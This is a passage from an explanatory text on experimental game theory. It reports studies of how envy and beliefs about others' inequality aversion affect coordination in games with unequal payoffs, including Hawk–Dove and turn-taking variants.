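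Player 1 prefers the unequal outcome at any β that Fehr and Schmidt allow. Player 2 gains 25 points from it but falls behind, so even mild envy makes her prefer the equal outcome. Each column of the table is based on 20 pairs.

| Player 1's points in the unequal outcome | 250 | 325 | 375 | 400 | 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α above which player 2 prefers the equal outcome | – | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
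| Player 2s who chose the unequal option | 65% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Player 1s who chose the unequal option | 70% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 65% |

As the gap grew, the share of players choosing the unequal option fell from 80% to 50% among those who would get ahead, at least at first. Those who would fall behind did not avoid it. In the questionnaires, many people wrote that they had tried to anticipate the other player's choice. Chmura and colleagues conclude that players' belief that others dislike inequality explains the results better than their own dislike of it.

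Player 1s were too pessimistic about whether player 2s would choose the unequal option. At 375 points, a money-maximising player 1 should choose that option if she thinks player 2 is at least 37.5% likely to choose it, and 70% of player 2s did. Across the five treatments in the table, 48 of 100 pairs failed to match, and only nine settled on the equal outcome.

The samples are small, and the number of pairs reaching the unequal outcome stayed between 7 and 10 out of 20, with no clear trend. In a follow-up with 61 pairs, player 1s again began to avoid the unequal option at a smaller gap than player 2s. The same kind of mistaken belief could explain why the favoured players in Bland and colleagues' unequal prisoner's dilemma cooperated so little.

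### When comparison helps and when it gets in the way

Comparing payoffs helps players settle on an equilibrium when one is clearly the most equal and the player who gives way still gains enough from it. The asymmetric Hawk–Dove game meets both conditions. Taking turns can meet them too, if players compare total payoffs and trust each other to keep to the pattern.

When every equilibrium is equally unequal, players on both sides who compare payoffs have a reason to hold out for the equilibrium that favours them. Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024), in *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, had two groups of about seven people play a version of the coffee-shop game for 100 rounds with changing partners. They measured stability as the difference between the two groups in the share of members choosing the better-paid action, which is 1 when everyone in one group chooses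 it and no one in the other does. By round 50, stability averaged 0.81 when the two actions paid 75 and 50, but only 0.45 when they paid 100 and 25. When they raised inequality halfway through, stability fell, and members of the worse-paid group were the first to rebel.

This is consistent with envy, because the cutoff for α falls from 2 to 1/3 between these payoffs. But Barr and colleagues note that players who sometimes make mistakes could produce the same pattern without envy, since the better-paid action also becomes more tempting. Envy also can't be as strong as Fehr and Schmidt originally assumed. In their distribution, 70% of people have an α of at least 0.5 and would refuse the role that pays 25, which would keep stability at or below 0.3, but stability recovered to 0.74 after a sudden change to payoffs of 100 and 25.

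Players can also agree that fairness matters and still disagree about what it requires. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, studied long repeated games in which Ann's preferred outcome can pay her more than Bob's preferred outcome pays him. Suppose Ann's outcome gives her 20 points and Bob nothing, while Bob's gives him 10 points and Ann nothing. Strict turn-taking gives them equal opportunities, but Ann averages 10 points per round and Bob averages 5. To earn equal amounts, they must play Bob's outcome twice for every time they play Ann's, which gives each of them about 6.7 points per round. If they compare totals, Bob prefers equal earnings at any α, while Ann prefers strict turn-taking unless her β is above 2/3.

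Pairs coordinated in less than half of these unequal games. By contrast, Romero and Zhang cite an earlier experiment with symmetric payoffs in which people took turns in more than 80% of games. Most pairs who coordinated in the unequal games chose equal earnings or a compromise between equality and the largest joint earnings. Pairs who began with the most unequal game were more likely to equalise earnings, while those who began with a symmetric game were more likely to keep taking strict turns.

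Players can avoid this argument by using a cue unrelated to payoffs. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) found that unequal payoffs did not stop players from coordinating when they could use the labels on their options to do so.
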